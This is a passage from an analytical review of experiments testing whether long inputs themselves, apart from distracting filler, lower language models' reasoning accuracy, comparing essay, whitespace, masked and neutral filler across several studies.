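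That result limits how far the losses in Llama and Mistral generalise. The evidence was scattered, and the inputs were several times longer than in Du and colleagues' experiment, yet two stronger models made almost no mistakes. But the questions were easy, and a test on which models score close to 100% can miss a moderate decline in reasoning.

A harder test from the same study does show losses. The input is a made-up book with a sentence in which Stuart mentions having been vegan for years. One question asks which character can't eat fish-based meals. Another asks who can't eat brandade, so the model also has to know that brandade contains fish. As inputs grew from 10,000 to 1 million characters, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct answers out of 16 fell from 16 to 15 on questions of the first kind and from 15 to 5 on the second. The model may not have found the relevant sentence at all on the second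 kind, because "brandade" is a much weaker clue to it than "fish" is. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that the model found the evidence and failed to use it, even though both kinds of question depend on the same sentences.

Citations could in principle show whether a model found the evidence, because a wrong answer with the right line number would mean that it had. Banerjee and colleagues emphasise averages for the opposite mismatch, correct answers with incomplete citations. When they added a second sentence stating the linking fact, models answered correctly 76.2% of the time but gave a correct answer with complete citations only 49.9% of the time. About a quarter of all responses were therefore correct but incompletely cited. The linking fact was common knowledge, so the models may often have supplied it from memory. This makes an incomplete citation weak evidence that a model missed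 something. Complete recitation is also weak evidence that a model used everything it recited.

Asking for citations may also change the answers, as asking for reasoning does. On questions like the one about brandade, telling the models to reason briefly before giving their answer and citations raised accuracy for every model tested, by 12.3 points on average. This is a reason to be cautious about the MMLU result, because its prompt allows no reasoning. Some of the 21.2 points might disappear if Llama could reason briefly first, though nobody seems to have checked.

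Sorting a model's errors after it answers avoids the problem of changing the prompt. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) does this for LongBench-v2, a test built on long documents. For a model trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning, it reports 17.7% evidence errors (failed or incomplete retrieval) and 20.7% reasoning errors (flawed logic despite correct evidence). By this count, the model made at least as many errors with the correct evidence as without it. But hard questions can cause reasoning errors at any length, and the comparison doesn't include shorter versions of the same questions, so it can't show that length caused the errors.

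In real tasks, a model can also stop searching too early because nobody tells it where the evidence ends. A recitation test would not reveal this failure. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents whose inputs grow as they work, describes an agent that fetched the first 100 products in a catalogue, found none that met the requirements and concluded that no such product existed, because it had misjudged how much it had seen. Du and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude this failure, which makes the experiment cleaner but less like the work that agents do.

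Another design compares a model's results on several versions of the same item. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) gives a model each question with no evidence, with the evidence alone, with the full input and with passages chosen by a search system. The version without evidence would be particularly useful for MMLU, because the four options stay next to the instruction to answer and a model can sometimes guess the right one without reading the problem. Du and colleagues report no such baseline, so we don't know whether Llama's 39.0% is higher than its score would be from the options alone. If it isn't, Llama hardly used the evidence in the long inputs, even though it could recite that evidence.

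### Essays as a source of distraction

Even a model that retrieves everything might do worse because the essays distract it. The results give this some support, since the presence of the essays seems to matter more than their amount. Llama lost 24.2 points on MMLU in total, 21.4 of them with the first 7,500 tokens of essays, and did slightly better with 15,000 tokens than with 7,500. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.6% to 49.3% with only 3,750 tokens, more than half of its eventual loss.

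However, the evidence's falling share of attention could produce a similar curve. Unless the attention scores adjust, that share falls much more when the input grows from a few hundred tokens to several thousand than when the input next doubles, so an early loss fits both explanations.

The essays are unlikely to compete strongly with the evidence, because an essay about start-up companies doesn't assign values to variables or describe a rival function to write. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) measures accuracy and attention to the evidence in the same trials, and concludes that competing passages cause most of the loss that grows with length in retrieval tasks. If that were also true of problem solving, the essays should have done only modest harm, but Llama lost 85 points on variable sums. Either unrelated prose distracts these models in some other way, or something about the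 added length causes the loss.

Du and colleagues respond to this objection with experiments. They replaced the essays with blank space and then masked the filler altogether, and accuracy still fell. They report no recitation scores for those runs, so the 3-point limit on what retrieval could explain applies only to the runs with essays.

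## Filler that carries little or no information

Showing that length itself harms reasoning requires filler that doesn't distract the model, and essays may distract it. Du and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with spaces in place of the essays. They chose spaces because they carry almost no information and are a natural separator. A model can't mistake a space for the value of a variable or for a rival answer. But 30,000 spaces aren't necessarily neutral, because a model may also handle an input badly when it is unusual.

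### Spaces in place of essays

Both open models still lost accuracy on all four tasks. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, losses ranged from 7 points for Llama on GSM8K to 48 points for Llama on variable sums. Mistral lost 30 points on GSM8K. The figures below are losses in percentage points at 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model and task | Essays between evidence and question | Spaces between evidence and question | Spaces before the evidence |
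|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, variable sums | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 |

Spaces did less harm than essays in every row, so the content of the essays probably accounts for part of the original losses. The difference is greatest on variable sums, where 7,500 tokens of filler lowered Llama's score by 59 points when the filler was essays and by only 8 when it was spaces. The text of the essays, rather than the number of tokens, therefore caused most of the early collapse on that task.

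The losses also built up differently across tasks. On variable sums, Llama lost 12 points at 15,000 spaces and 48 at 30,000. On MMLU, it lost 11.5 points at just 3,750 spaces, more than half of its eventual loss. This early loss is consistent with the evidence receiving a smaller share of attention as spaces are added. Explaining the sums the same way requires another assumption, such as that addition works until that share falls below some threshold.

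Mistral's 30-point loss on GSM8K is uncertain because the sample may have been only 50 problems. Its scores in that series are 70, 50, 58, 46 and 40, all even whole numbers, as they would be with a sample of that size. Each score would then have a margin of error of about 13 points, which would also explain why Mistral did better with 7,500 spaces than with 3,750.

### Spaces ahead of the evidence

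Du and colleagues next put the spaces before the evidence, so that the question followed the evidence directly. If the distance between them were the whole problem, accuracy should have returned to its level on short inputs.

Moving the spaces restored only part of the lost accuracy. The largest losses were 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, both on variable sums. Du and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls with length "regardless of the relative position between evidence and question". Accuracy did fall in both arrangements, but moving the spaces reduced the loss by more than a third in four of the eight rows, so the distance between evidence and question does seem to affect the size of the loss on some tasks.

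Llama's result on MMLU supports their case best. It lost 20.2 points with the spaces in the middle and 19.4 with the spaces in front. With the spaces in front, the problem is right next to the answer options, and the filler resembles neither. Llama is unlikely to have missed the problem in that arrangement, though no recitation test confirms this.

The 17-point loss for Mistral is weaker evidence. Mistral scored 3 points above its starting score with 18,750 spaces and 3 points below it with 22,500. It lost 15 points at 26,250 and 17 at 30,000, when the input had nearly filled its context window. The drop may therefore be due more to nearing the window's limit than to length in general. Llama's input was far from filling its context window, and its loss on the same task grew more steadily, from 8 points at 7,500 spaces to 20 at 30,000.

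The starting scores show roughly how much these single runs vary. Without filler, the two arrangements should produce the same prompt, but Mistral's starting score on GSM8K was 70.0% in one set of runs and 64.2% in the other. A difference of a few points between the table's columns therefore means little.

### Closed models from 2024 and early 2025

Du and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.0 with spaces between the evidence and the question. The first column of figures gives accuracy without filler, and the others give the change in points.

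| Model and task | No filler | 7,500 spaces | 15,000 spaces | 30,000 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, variable sums | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 87.8% | −7.0 | −8.5 | −7.0 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 82.4% | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 68.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.1 |
| Claude, variable sums | 90.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 | −4.8 |
| Claude, GSM8K | 95.3% | −3.8 | −5.2 | −6.0 |
| Claude, MMLU | 82.2% | −41.7 | −38.8 | −67.6 |
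| Claude, HumanEval | 90.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0, variable sums | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0, GSM8K | 83.2% | +7.7 | +8.6 | +6.2 |
| Gemini 2.0, MMLU | 81.9% | −3.0 | −3.5 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0, HumanEval | 86.0% | −11.0 | −2.5 | −1.8 |

Apart from Claude on MMLU, no model lost more than 7 points at 30,000 spaces. Gemini did better on GSM8K with spaces than without them.

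Several of the losses also do not grow with length. GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K with both 7,500 and 30,000 spaces, while Gemini's loss on HumanEval shrank from 11.0 points to 1.8. Claude's loss on GSM8K and Gemini's on MMLU are small but do grow with each increase in length. These results show that spaces can affect stronger models, but they are poor evidence that more spaces do more harm.

Claude's loss on MMLU needs a different explanation, because its accuracy at 30,000 spaces was 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had merely lost track of the problem should have scored about 25%. Many of Claude's responses probably didn't name an option, perhaps because it remarked on the blank space or asked for the missing text. Such responses count as wrong, but they don't show that the model reasoned badly.

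The preprint also appears to contain errors. Claude's scores on variable sums and HumanEval are identical at every length. They probably belong to HumanEval, because they include 90.2%, which is 148 correct answers out of HumanEval's 164 problems. The other models' scores on variable sums are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 sums, and a score of 90.2% is impossible on 100 sums. If the scores do belong to HumanEval, Claude's result on variable sums is missing. The model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text but Claude 3.5 in the table. The text also gives Gemini's gain on GSM8K as 8.6 points with 30,000 spaces, but the table lists that gain under 15,000.

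### How many tokens the spaces make

It is unclear how long these inputs were, because Du and colleagues measure the filler in "space tokens" but don't explain how they counted them. For the x3 example, they use "25000 space tokens" and "25000 white spaces" interchangeably.

A run of 30,000 spaces often comes to fewer than 30,000 tokens. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, merge a run of spaces into a few longer tokens, which keeps indented code short. If a tokenizer packed 16 spaces into each token, 30,000 spaces would be only 1,875 tokens. With an open model, an experimenter can avoid this by inserting the single-space token 30,000 times. Closed models usually take text as input, and the company's tokenizer then determines the number of tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini may have lost so little performance partly because their inputs were much shorter than the lengths in the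 column headings.

Inserting single-space tokens directly would give the input the right number of tokens. But if the model's tokenizer normally merges spaces, the model would almost never have seen a long series of single-space tokens in training.

### Blank tokens as unusual input

A space takes part in attention like any other token. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested whether models can use such tokens. They inserted between 16 and 8,192 filler tokens just before the final "Answer:" in a prompt, on the theory that extra positions let the model do more computation.

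A small number of spaces sometimes helped. On MMLU, SmolLM2-1.7B rose from 40.6% to 44.5% with 128 spaces, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 65.0% to 67.5% with 512. But Gemma-3-4B lost 2 to 3 points at every number tested. In one question that Gemma answered correctly only with filler, Jang and colleagues found that some of the spaces attended strongly to a key word in the question and to the correct option. This shows that the spaces weren't inert, but one example can't show that this attention produced the answer.

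Larger numbers of spaces sharply reduced accuracy. Llama still scored 64.4% with 1,024 spaces, but only 32.5% with 2,048 and 25.7% with 8,192, which is about chance level. Qwen2.5-32B fell from 82.0% with 1,024 spaces to 45.9% with 2,048. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B declined later, scoring 78.2% with 2,048 spaces and 48.7% with 4,096. Jang and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the option letters, so badly formatted responses can't explain these drops.

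Such a sudden fall is hard to attribute to a shrinking share of attention, because these three models had barely declined at a thousand spaces, which is already several times the number of tokens in a typical multiple-choice question. Distance is also an unlikely cause, since 2,048 tokens is short for models with context windows of about 131,000. Jang and colleagues suggest that models haven't learned to handle long repetitions of filler because they are rare in training data.

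The type of filler token also affected accuracy. Padding tokens are placeholders that bring short inputs up to a common length, and software normally hides them from the model. Adding more than 64 of them sharply lowered accuracy in every model except Llama, which has no padding token and received an end-of-text marker instead. Fillers with the same length and equally little meaning can therefore lower accuracy by very different amounts.

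These results don't carry over directly to the experiment by Du and colleagues, in which Llama still scored 43.0% on MMLU with 30,000 spaces. Du and colleagues put the answer options and the instruction after the spaces, whereas Jang and colleagues put only the word "Answer:" there. But the results do show that when thousands of blanks lower a model's score, the model may be reacting to the blanks themselves rather than to the input's length.

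That reaction can't easily explain all the losses, though. The essays are ordinary English, and they lowered Llama's and Mistral's scores more than spaces did on every task. If spaces lowered scores because they are strange input, essays must have done so for another reason, such as distraction. Both causes may well contribute, and which filler does more harm varies, since Liu later found that whitespace lowered MMLU scores far more than ordinary text did. Made-up words would avoid the repetition, but they too are unlike models' usual input.

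### Ordinary text with no bearing on the question

Three studies from 2026 lengthened inputs with ordinary irrelevant text and mostly found small losses. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave models many short items at once and asked for a combined result, such as the number of positive reviews in a list. They used only items that every model had handled correctly one at a time. To lengthen the input without adding items, they added seven repetitions of a few stock sentences about grass, sky and sun to each item. The average item grew from 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates for a given number of items remained "broadly similar".

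The comparison is most useful for lists of medium size. A two-item list gains only about 380 tokens of filler, and with 1,000 items no model succeeded more than 40% of the time even without filler. A 100-item list gains roughly 19,000 tokens, comparable to the length of the inputs that lowered Llama's and Mistral's performance. However, the filler may have been unusually easy to ignore because it came between markers that labelled it as irrelevant. Chen and colleagues also note that they didn't test extremely long inputs, where length might matter more.

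The number of items had a much clearer effect. Across all inputs, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with length. When Chen and colleagues compared only inputs with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero. Much of the apparent effect of length in such tasks probably comes from having more items to process.

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, used whole documents as filler. The answer to each of their 270 questions is in one long document, and they added two or four others, chosen either at random or for their similar topic. Adding four random documents raised the median input from about 116,000 to 362,000 characters. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.8% for GPT-5 mini, from 73.3% to 71.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 74.4% to 70.7% for Grok 4.3. Adding four documents on a similar topic lowered GPT-5 mini's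 accuracy by 5.6 points, almost four times as much as adding random ones, but lowered Gemini's slightly less than random ones did.

Random documents lowered all three scores, but the losses are small and each figure comes from a single run, so they may be partly chance. A more serious limitation is that even the shortest condition contains a long document. GPT-5 mini's 76.3% baseline would therefore already include any early loss like Llama's on MMLU. The study shows that adding unrelated text to an already long input does little further harm, but it doesn't establish that length itself is harmless.

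In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with three models that answer questions about images. They replaced the irrelevant images with black ones of the same size. Five black images lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while five real but irrelevant images lowered it by 13.3, so the added length alone accounted for about a quarter of the loss.

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the runs with spaces before the evidence. They placed a complete GSM8K problem in the middle or at the end of roughly 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler. The filler was other problems with worked solutions, other problems without solutions, or neutral prose from Wikipedia and news articles. They tested five models with neutral prose, using 50 problems in each condition.

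| Model | No filler | 8,000 tokens, problem at end | 32,000 tokens, problem at end | 64,000 tokens, problem at end | 64,000 tokens, problem in middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 92% | 92% | 94% | 90% | 58% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 100% | 96% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 96% | 84% | 92% | 86% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 96% | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 92% | 94% | 94% | 98% | 96% |

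Neutral prose barely lowered accuracy when the problem came at the end. The five models averaged 95.2% without filler and 94.0% with 64,000 tokens of it. Only GLM-4.7-FlashX lost much, and it lost more at 8,000 tokens than at 64,000. With 50 problems, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a loss like Llama's 7.1 points on GSM8K could go unnoticed in one model but would be hard to miss in all five. The use of newer and larger models can't fully explain the small losses, because Qwen 2.5-7B is about as big as Llama and Mistral and lost only 2 points.

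GSM8K is a lenient test, however, because Llama and Mistral had lost only 7 to 8 points on it when the evidence was next to the question. They lost more on other tasks, and none of the three studies with ordinary text repeats the MMLU test, which allows no written steps. Zhang and colleagues did try multiple-choice science questions. With 8,000 tokens of unanswered questions as filler, three models lost 28 to 46 points, even though the real question came last. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to confusion between the filler and the real question, which have the same format. They didn't test neutral prose on this task, so it is unclear how much the models would lose without that resemblance.

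Moving the GSM8K problem to the middle changed the results for some models. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash solved every problem surrounded by neutral prose but only 8% of those surrounded by worked solutions. Most of its wrong answers with the worked solutions matched the answer to one of the other problems, which suggests distraction. Across two sets of runs that Zhang and colleagues combined, Qwen lost about 30 points of accuracy even with neutral prose, at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

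Encyclopedia prose barely lowered Qwen's accuracy when it came before the problem, but lowered it by about a third when it was placed on both sides. The prose was about something else, so Qwen can't have taken a rival answer from it. Qwen may have failed to find the problem, though, since Zhang and colleagues didn't test retrieval. Experimenters should call a filler neutral only after testing it with the model and arrangement they are using.

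## Hiding the filler from attention

To keep filler from distracting Llama and Mistral, Du and colleagues masked every filler token, so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. Accuracy still fell. This result comes closer than their others to showing that length does harm even without distraction. It has also drawn the most direct criticism, because a later study that left the filler visible found no loss on a simpler task.

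### What masking does to an input

Suppose that the evidence occupies positions 1 to 200, that 30,000 tokens of filler follow, and that the question starts at position 30,201. The model numbers all the tokens as usual. When a question token looks back over the input, the mask sets its scores for positions 201 to 30,200 to minus infinity. What the token at position $m$ draws from attention is then

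$$o_m = \frac{\sum_{j \in E} e^{s_{mj}} v_j \;+\; \sum_{j \in F} e^{-\infty} v_j \;+\; \sum_{j \in Q_m} e^{s_{mj}} v_j}{\sum_{j \in E} e^{s_{mj}} \;+\; \sum_{j \in F} e^{-\infty} \;+\; \sum_{j \in Q_m} e^{s_{mj}}}$$

Here $E$ is the evidence, $F$ is the filler and $Q_m$ is the part of the question up to position $m$. $s_{mj}$ is the score token $m$ gives to token $j$, and $v_j$ is token $j$'s value vector. Both sums over the filler are zero.

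The question's vectors therefore contain no information from the filler at any layer. The evidence's vectors don't either, because the filler comes after the evidence. So an experimenter could delete all 30,000 filler tokens and get the same answer, provided the question still started at position 30,201 rather than 201.

*Shuffle the Context* (2026), which describes a method for training models on long inputs, uses this kind of renumbering on purpose. Applied to the example, its rule is

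$$r_i = \begin{cases} i, & i \le 200 \\ i + 30{,}000, & i > 200 \end{cases}$$

where $i$ is a token's place among the visible tokens and $r_i$ is the position number it receives. The jump from 200 to 30,201 is a positional gap. It changes some distances and leaves others alone:

| Distance | Short input | Masked input |
|---|---|---|
| Between neighbouring tokens of the evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Between neighbouring tokens of the question | 1 | 1 |
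| From the last token of the evidence to the first of the question | 1 | 30,001 |
| From the first token of the evidence to the first of the question | 200 | 30,200 |

Under rotary encoding, position numbers affect attention scores only through the differences between them, so high numbers do no harm in themselves. Numbering the whole short input from 30,001 upwards would leave every score unchanged. Only the distances across the gap matter, and masking adds exactly 30,000 to each.

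### Losses without visible filler

Du and colleagues masked up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the evidence and the question. The table gives each model's accuracy without filler and the change in points at four filler lengths. The last column gives the change with 30,000 unmasked spaces in the same place.

| Model and task | No filler | 3,750 masked | 7,500 masked | 15,000 masked | 30,000 masked | 30,000 visible spaces |
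|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 97.0% | −11.0 | −35.0 | −24.0 | −50.0 | −48.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86.1% | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.3 | −19.6 | −7.0 |
| Llama, MMLU | 62.8% | −11.3 | −15.9 | −15.5 | −21.1 | −20.2 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | −5.5 | −22.0 | −16.5 | −50.0 | −31.7 |
| Mistral, variable sums | 66.0% | −5.0 | −11.0 | −19.0 | −34.0 | −28.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 64.5% | −2.1 | −4.8 | −8.2 | −15.1 | −30.0 |
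| Mistral, MMLU | 53.8% | −4.7 | −7.5 | −11.0 | −11.8 | −14.0 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | −7.3 | −8.5 | −10.4 | −7.9 | −11.0 |

Accuracy fell in every masked condition. Llama had the largest relative loss on HumanEval, where it solved 94 of the 164 programming problems without filler and 12 with 30,000 masked tokens. Du and colleagues contrast this 50-point loss with a loss of "only 19.4%" when the filler was spaces. That figure seems to be a slip, because their detailed results give a loss of 31.7 points for HumanEval with spaces between the evidence and the question, while 19.4 is Llama's loss on MMLU with the spaces in front of the evidence. The masked loss is still much larger, but the difference is 18 points rather than 31.

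They conclude from these runs that performance suffers even with "zero distraction", and that input length is itself a cause. The argument is by elimination. The model can't attend to the filler, so the drop can't come from confusing filler with evidence or from a bad reaction to a long run of blanks. The visible tokens are the same as in the short input, so the drop in accuracy must come from the distance between them.

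The masked runs show that a gap of 30,000 positions lowers these two models' accuracy. They don't show whether the same distance does the same harm in an ordinary long input, where text fills the gap, and some of the figures in the table suggest that it may not.

Visible filler puts the evidence as far from the question as masked filler does, and it can also take attention or distract the model. If these effects added up, masking the filler could only reduce the loss. Masking did reduce Mistral's loss on three of the four tasks. Llama lost more with masked filler than with spaces on all four, by a trivial margin on MMLU and variable sums but by 12.6 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on HumanEval. On GSM8K, Llama also lost more with masked filler than with essays, 19.6 points against 12.3. Either visible filler somehow offsets part of the harm from distance, or masking does harm of its own.

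Llama's score on the sums also doesn't fall steadily as the gap grows. Among the lengths that the table leaves out, Llama lost 48 points at 22,500 masked tokens, 70 at 26,250, and 50 at 30,000. Each score probably comes from a single run of 100 sums, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance could explain some of this variation. But the 20-point recovery between the last two lengths is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that scores fall as distance increases.

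### The same filler left visible

Yinuo Liu's *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (November 2026) adds a control that the masked runs lacked, in which the same filler stays at the same positions but the model can attend to it. If distance is what lowers accuracy, accuracy should be low whether the filler is masked or visible.

The main task is a lookup. One statement in the input gives a value to a key, as a list might give a locker number for a name, and the question asks for the value of that key. There is nothing to work out. Liu compared four conditions:

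- a short input with only the evidence and the question;
- a longer input with neutral filler, which serves as the visible control;
- an input in which competing statements, written in the same format as the evidence, take the place of the neutral filler;
- an input in which the model can't attend to the filler, though the position numbers still count through it.

For the last condition, Liu deleted the filler and advanced the position numbers, and checked on a Llama model that this was equivalent to masking.

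Neutral filler had almost no effect on accuracy, which stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 across five open models from four families, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, received the longest inputs. At 32,000 tokens, its accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 with the neutral filler visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with the filler masked. Masking therefore lowered accuracy by about 45 points, although the same distance did no measurable harm when the filler was visible.

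This is a strong result for this task and model. The evidence is equally far from the question in both conditions, so distance alone can't explain why the model fails half the time in one of them. The first word of a question normally has other text immediately before it, but after masking, the nearest earlier token it can attend to is more than 30,000 positions away. Training on continuous text will rarely, if ever, include such an input.

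The lookup result also weakens the masked experiment, because if a gap can make a model fail half of its simplest lookups, retrieval may have failed in the masked runs too. No recitation test covers those runs. Qwen2.5-1.5B is much smaller than Llama or Mistral, and the larger models may cope better. A recitation test on the masked inputs would show whether they do, and it would take little compute because the model would process only a few hundred tokens.

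### Competing statements and the share of attention

Competing statements lowered accuracy far more than neutral text did. When they replaced the neutral filler at the same positions, accuracy fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. The length and distances were the same, so the content of the added text must account for nearly all of the drop.

The most harmful statements were those that gave the key in question a conflicting value. One such statement multiplied the model's loss by between 9 and 110, and each additional one increased it further. Loss here is the usual training measure, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so multiplying the loss by 9 raises that probability to the ninth power. If a model gave the correct value a probability of 99%, a ninefold increase in loss would reduce that to about 91%, and a 110-fold increase would reduce it to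 about 33%.

Accuracy was low when the filler contained rival values, but also when it consisted of statements about other keys in the evidence's format. Rival values can make the task ambiguous, since a reader who sees two locker numbers for the same name can't tell which is right without another rule. Statements about other keys leave the correct answer clear, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the low accuracy.

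Liu then looked for a quantity inside the models that would predict the loss from one trial to the next. Over 126,473 trials, the share of attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, while the logarithm of input length explained 2% to 8%. If attention explains half of the variance, predictions based on it have, on average, half the squared error of always guessing the mean.

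The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because how much variance a factor explains depends on how widely the experiment varied it and what else varied. Here the text around the evidence ranged from harmless prose to direct contradiction, which produced large differences in loss at any given length. Trials with only neutral filler would have had little loss to explain. The low figure for length is consistent with the finding that neutral filler is harmless in this task, but it isn't separate evidence for it.

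The correlation also does not show that attention is the cause. A model that is about to give a rival value will probably attend more to that value and less to the evidence, whatever caused the error. The attention account also has difficulty explaining why accuracy halved in the masked condition, where the filler could take no attention. The evidence's share of attention may still have fallen if the gap lowered its scores and the question's own tokens gained the difference, but that loss would not come from competition with the filler.

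### Exam questions with masked, neutral and blank filler

The lookup task doesn't test reasoning, so it can't by itself overturn a claim about reasoning. Liu therefore repeated the masked experiment on MMLU and found the same effect. Masking 30,000 tokens lowered scores by 11 to 18 points, close to Mistral's 11.8 and somewhat below Llama's 21.1, so the dispute isn't about whether the masked losses are real.

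At a length of 4,096 tokens, the replication also includes visible filler of two kinds:

| Filler, 4,096 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% | −1.6 |
| Masked | 53.9% | −5.2 |
| Whitespace, visible | 36.0% | −23.1 |

Neutral text did less harm than masking, as it had in the lookup task, but the difference was 3.6 points instead of 45. A loss of 1.6 points would fall within the margin of error even on 1,000 questions. These figures are consistent with the lookup results but are not strong evidence on their own.

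Visible spaces, the worst of the fillers here, harmed performance more than four times as much as masked tokens did. The apparent effect of masking therefore depends on which filler serves as the visible control. Masking seems to protect a model from most of the harm when compared with spaces, but seems to cause harm when compared with neutral text.

A small test in *VeriWorld* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning in simulated 3D environments, found a similar split in one recent commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding 750 words of repeated filler to the prompt cut its successes from 20 out of 20 to 7, while adding 750 words of coherent but irrelevant prose left it at 20. Seven other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, changed by at most one episode with either filler. Both padded versions allowed six rounds of action instead of the unpadded version's eight, so the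 lower limit can't explain the difference between the fillers. Claude seems to have reacted to the repetition. Results like these make losses from blank or repetitive filler weak evidence about the effect of length.

The masked losses on MMLU are harder to explain as a by-product of an odd input, because Du and colleagues had in effect already run visible controls on this task at full length, and accuracy still fell. With 30,000 tokens between the problem and the options, Llama lost 24.2 points when the filler was essays, 20.2 when it was spaces and 21.1 when it was masked. Whether the spaces were visible also made almost no difference to Llama's losses at shorter lengths, which were 11.5 points with visible spaces and 11.3 with masked tokens at 3,750 tokens, 15.9 for both at 7,500, and 15.3 and 15.5 at 15,000.

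Several explanations are possible:

- The distance between problem and options may do the damage in each case. But Llama lost nearly as much, 19.4 points, when the spaces came before the evidence and the problem stood right next to the options.
- Llama may be falling towards the score it would get from the options alone, in which case any serious disturbance would bring it to roughly the same place. That would account for the similar losses at 30,000 tokens, though not for the close match at 3,750, where Llama had lost only about half as much.
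- All these arrangements also put the options about 30,000 positions from the start of the input. Perhaps that distance matters more than the distance to the evidence.

None of these has been tested, and the agreement may be partly luck. But the criticism that masking merely replaces the ordinary effects of filler with an unrelated fault does not yet explain why the two sets of losses match so closely on this task.

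The two studies' results also differ for ordinary text. Llama lost 21.4 points on MMLU with 7,500 tokens of essays, while Liu found a loss of 1.6 points with 4,096 tokens of neutral text. The extra length is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The essays may be more distracting than Liu's text, or differences in the models and prompts may contribute. Testing both fillers on the same model would distinguish these possibilities.

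### Whether a gap can stand in for length

Work on saving memory gives the criticism some independent support. A model stores the keys and values of the tokens it has processed to avoid recomputing them, and some software discards part of this store when it grows too large. The remaining tokens usually keep their old position numbers, which leaves gaps. *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) reports that the quality of a model's output can collapse even when the software keeps 99% of the tokens. It attributes this to the broken numbering, since models like Llama 3 learned their position encoding from continuous text.

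If that diagnosis is right, small irregular gaps can be harmful even though they barely change the distances between tokens, which would favour unfamiliarity over distance as the explanation. But the diagnosis is an interpretation. Discarding tokens also removes information, and packing the remaining tokens together can scramble their order in ways that a single clean gap does not.

However, developers routinely use gaps in the position numbers as a substitute for length. *PoSE* (2023) describes a way to prepare a model for long inputs by training it only on short ones. The method cuts each training text into a few chunks and skips a random number of positions between them, so the model trains on large distances without processing thousands of extra tokens. *LongReD* (2025) calls skipped position numbers "widely employed" in training for long inputs. Training on gaps should help a model with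 long inputs only if a gap has something in common with a real long input.

Yet the same methods treat the gap as a departure from the model's training. *PoSE* keeps the numbering continuous within each chunk and limits the number of chunks, because each additional break moves the input further from what the model was originally trained on and may damage its existing abilities. *Shuffle the Context* runs a model twice on the same tokens, once with ordinary numbering and once with a gap at a random point, and trains it to make the same predictions both times. There would be little reason for this training if gaps already had no effect on the model's predictions.

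A gap creates large distances, as ordinary long inputs do, but it also creates an empty stretch, which they lack. How much each contributes to the performance loss under masking probably depends on the model's training. To test this, one could train a model on inputs with gaps and then repeat the masked test. If the masked loss disappeared while the loss with visible text stayed the same, the empty stretch would have caused the masked loss.

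The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both trace the losses under masking to the models' training. Du and colleagues connect these losses to earlier findings that training leaves models with a positional bias, and they propose that this bias also explains the harm done by length. The two sides disagree over whether a model that does worse when masking leaves a gap would also do worse with 30,000 tokens of harmless text. In the lookup task, the harmless text did not lower the model's performance.

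Even if we can learn little about ordinary long inputs from masking, the condition it creates occurs in practice. When an agent's software discards old tokens during a long session, a similar gap opens between a definition the agent still needs, near the start of the numbering, and its current step, tens of thousands of positions later. *PACE* (2026) describes a memory-management system for AI agents that renumbers the remaining tokens so that this distance never exceeds a set limit. The match isn't perfect, because the remaining tokens may have absorbed information from the discarded ones, whereas masked filler never influences anything. But a 50-point loss from a gap would be a practical concern for such systems.

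### How far the criticism reaches

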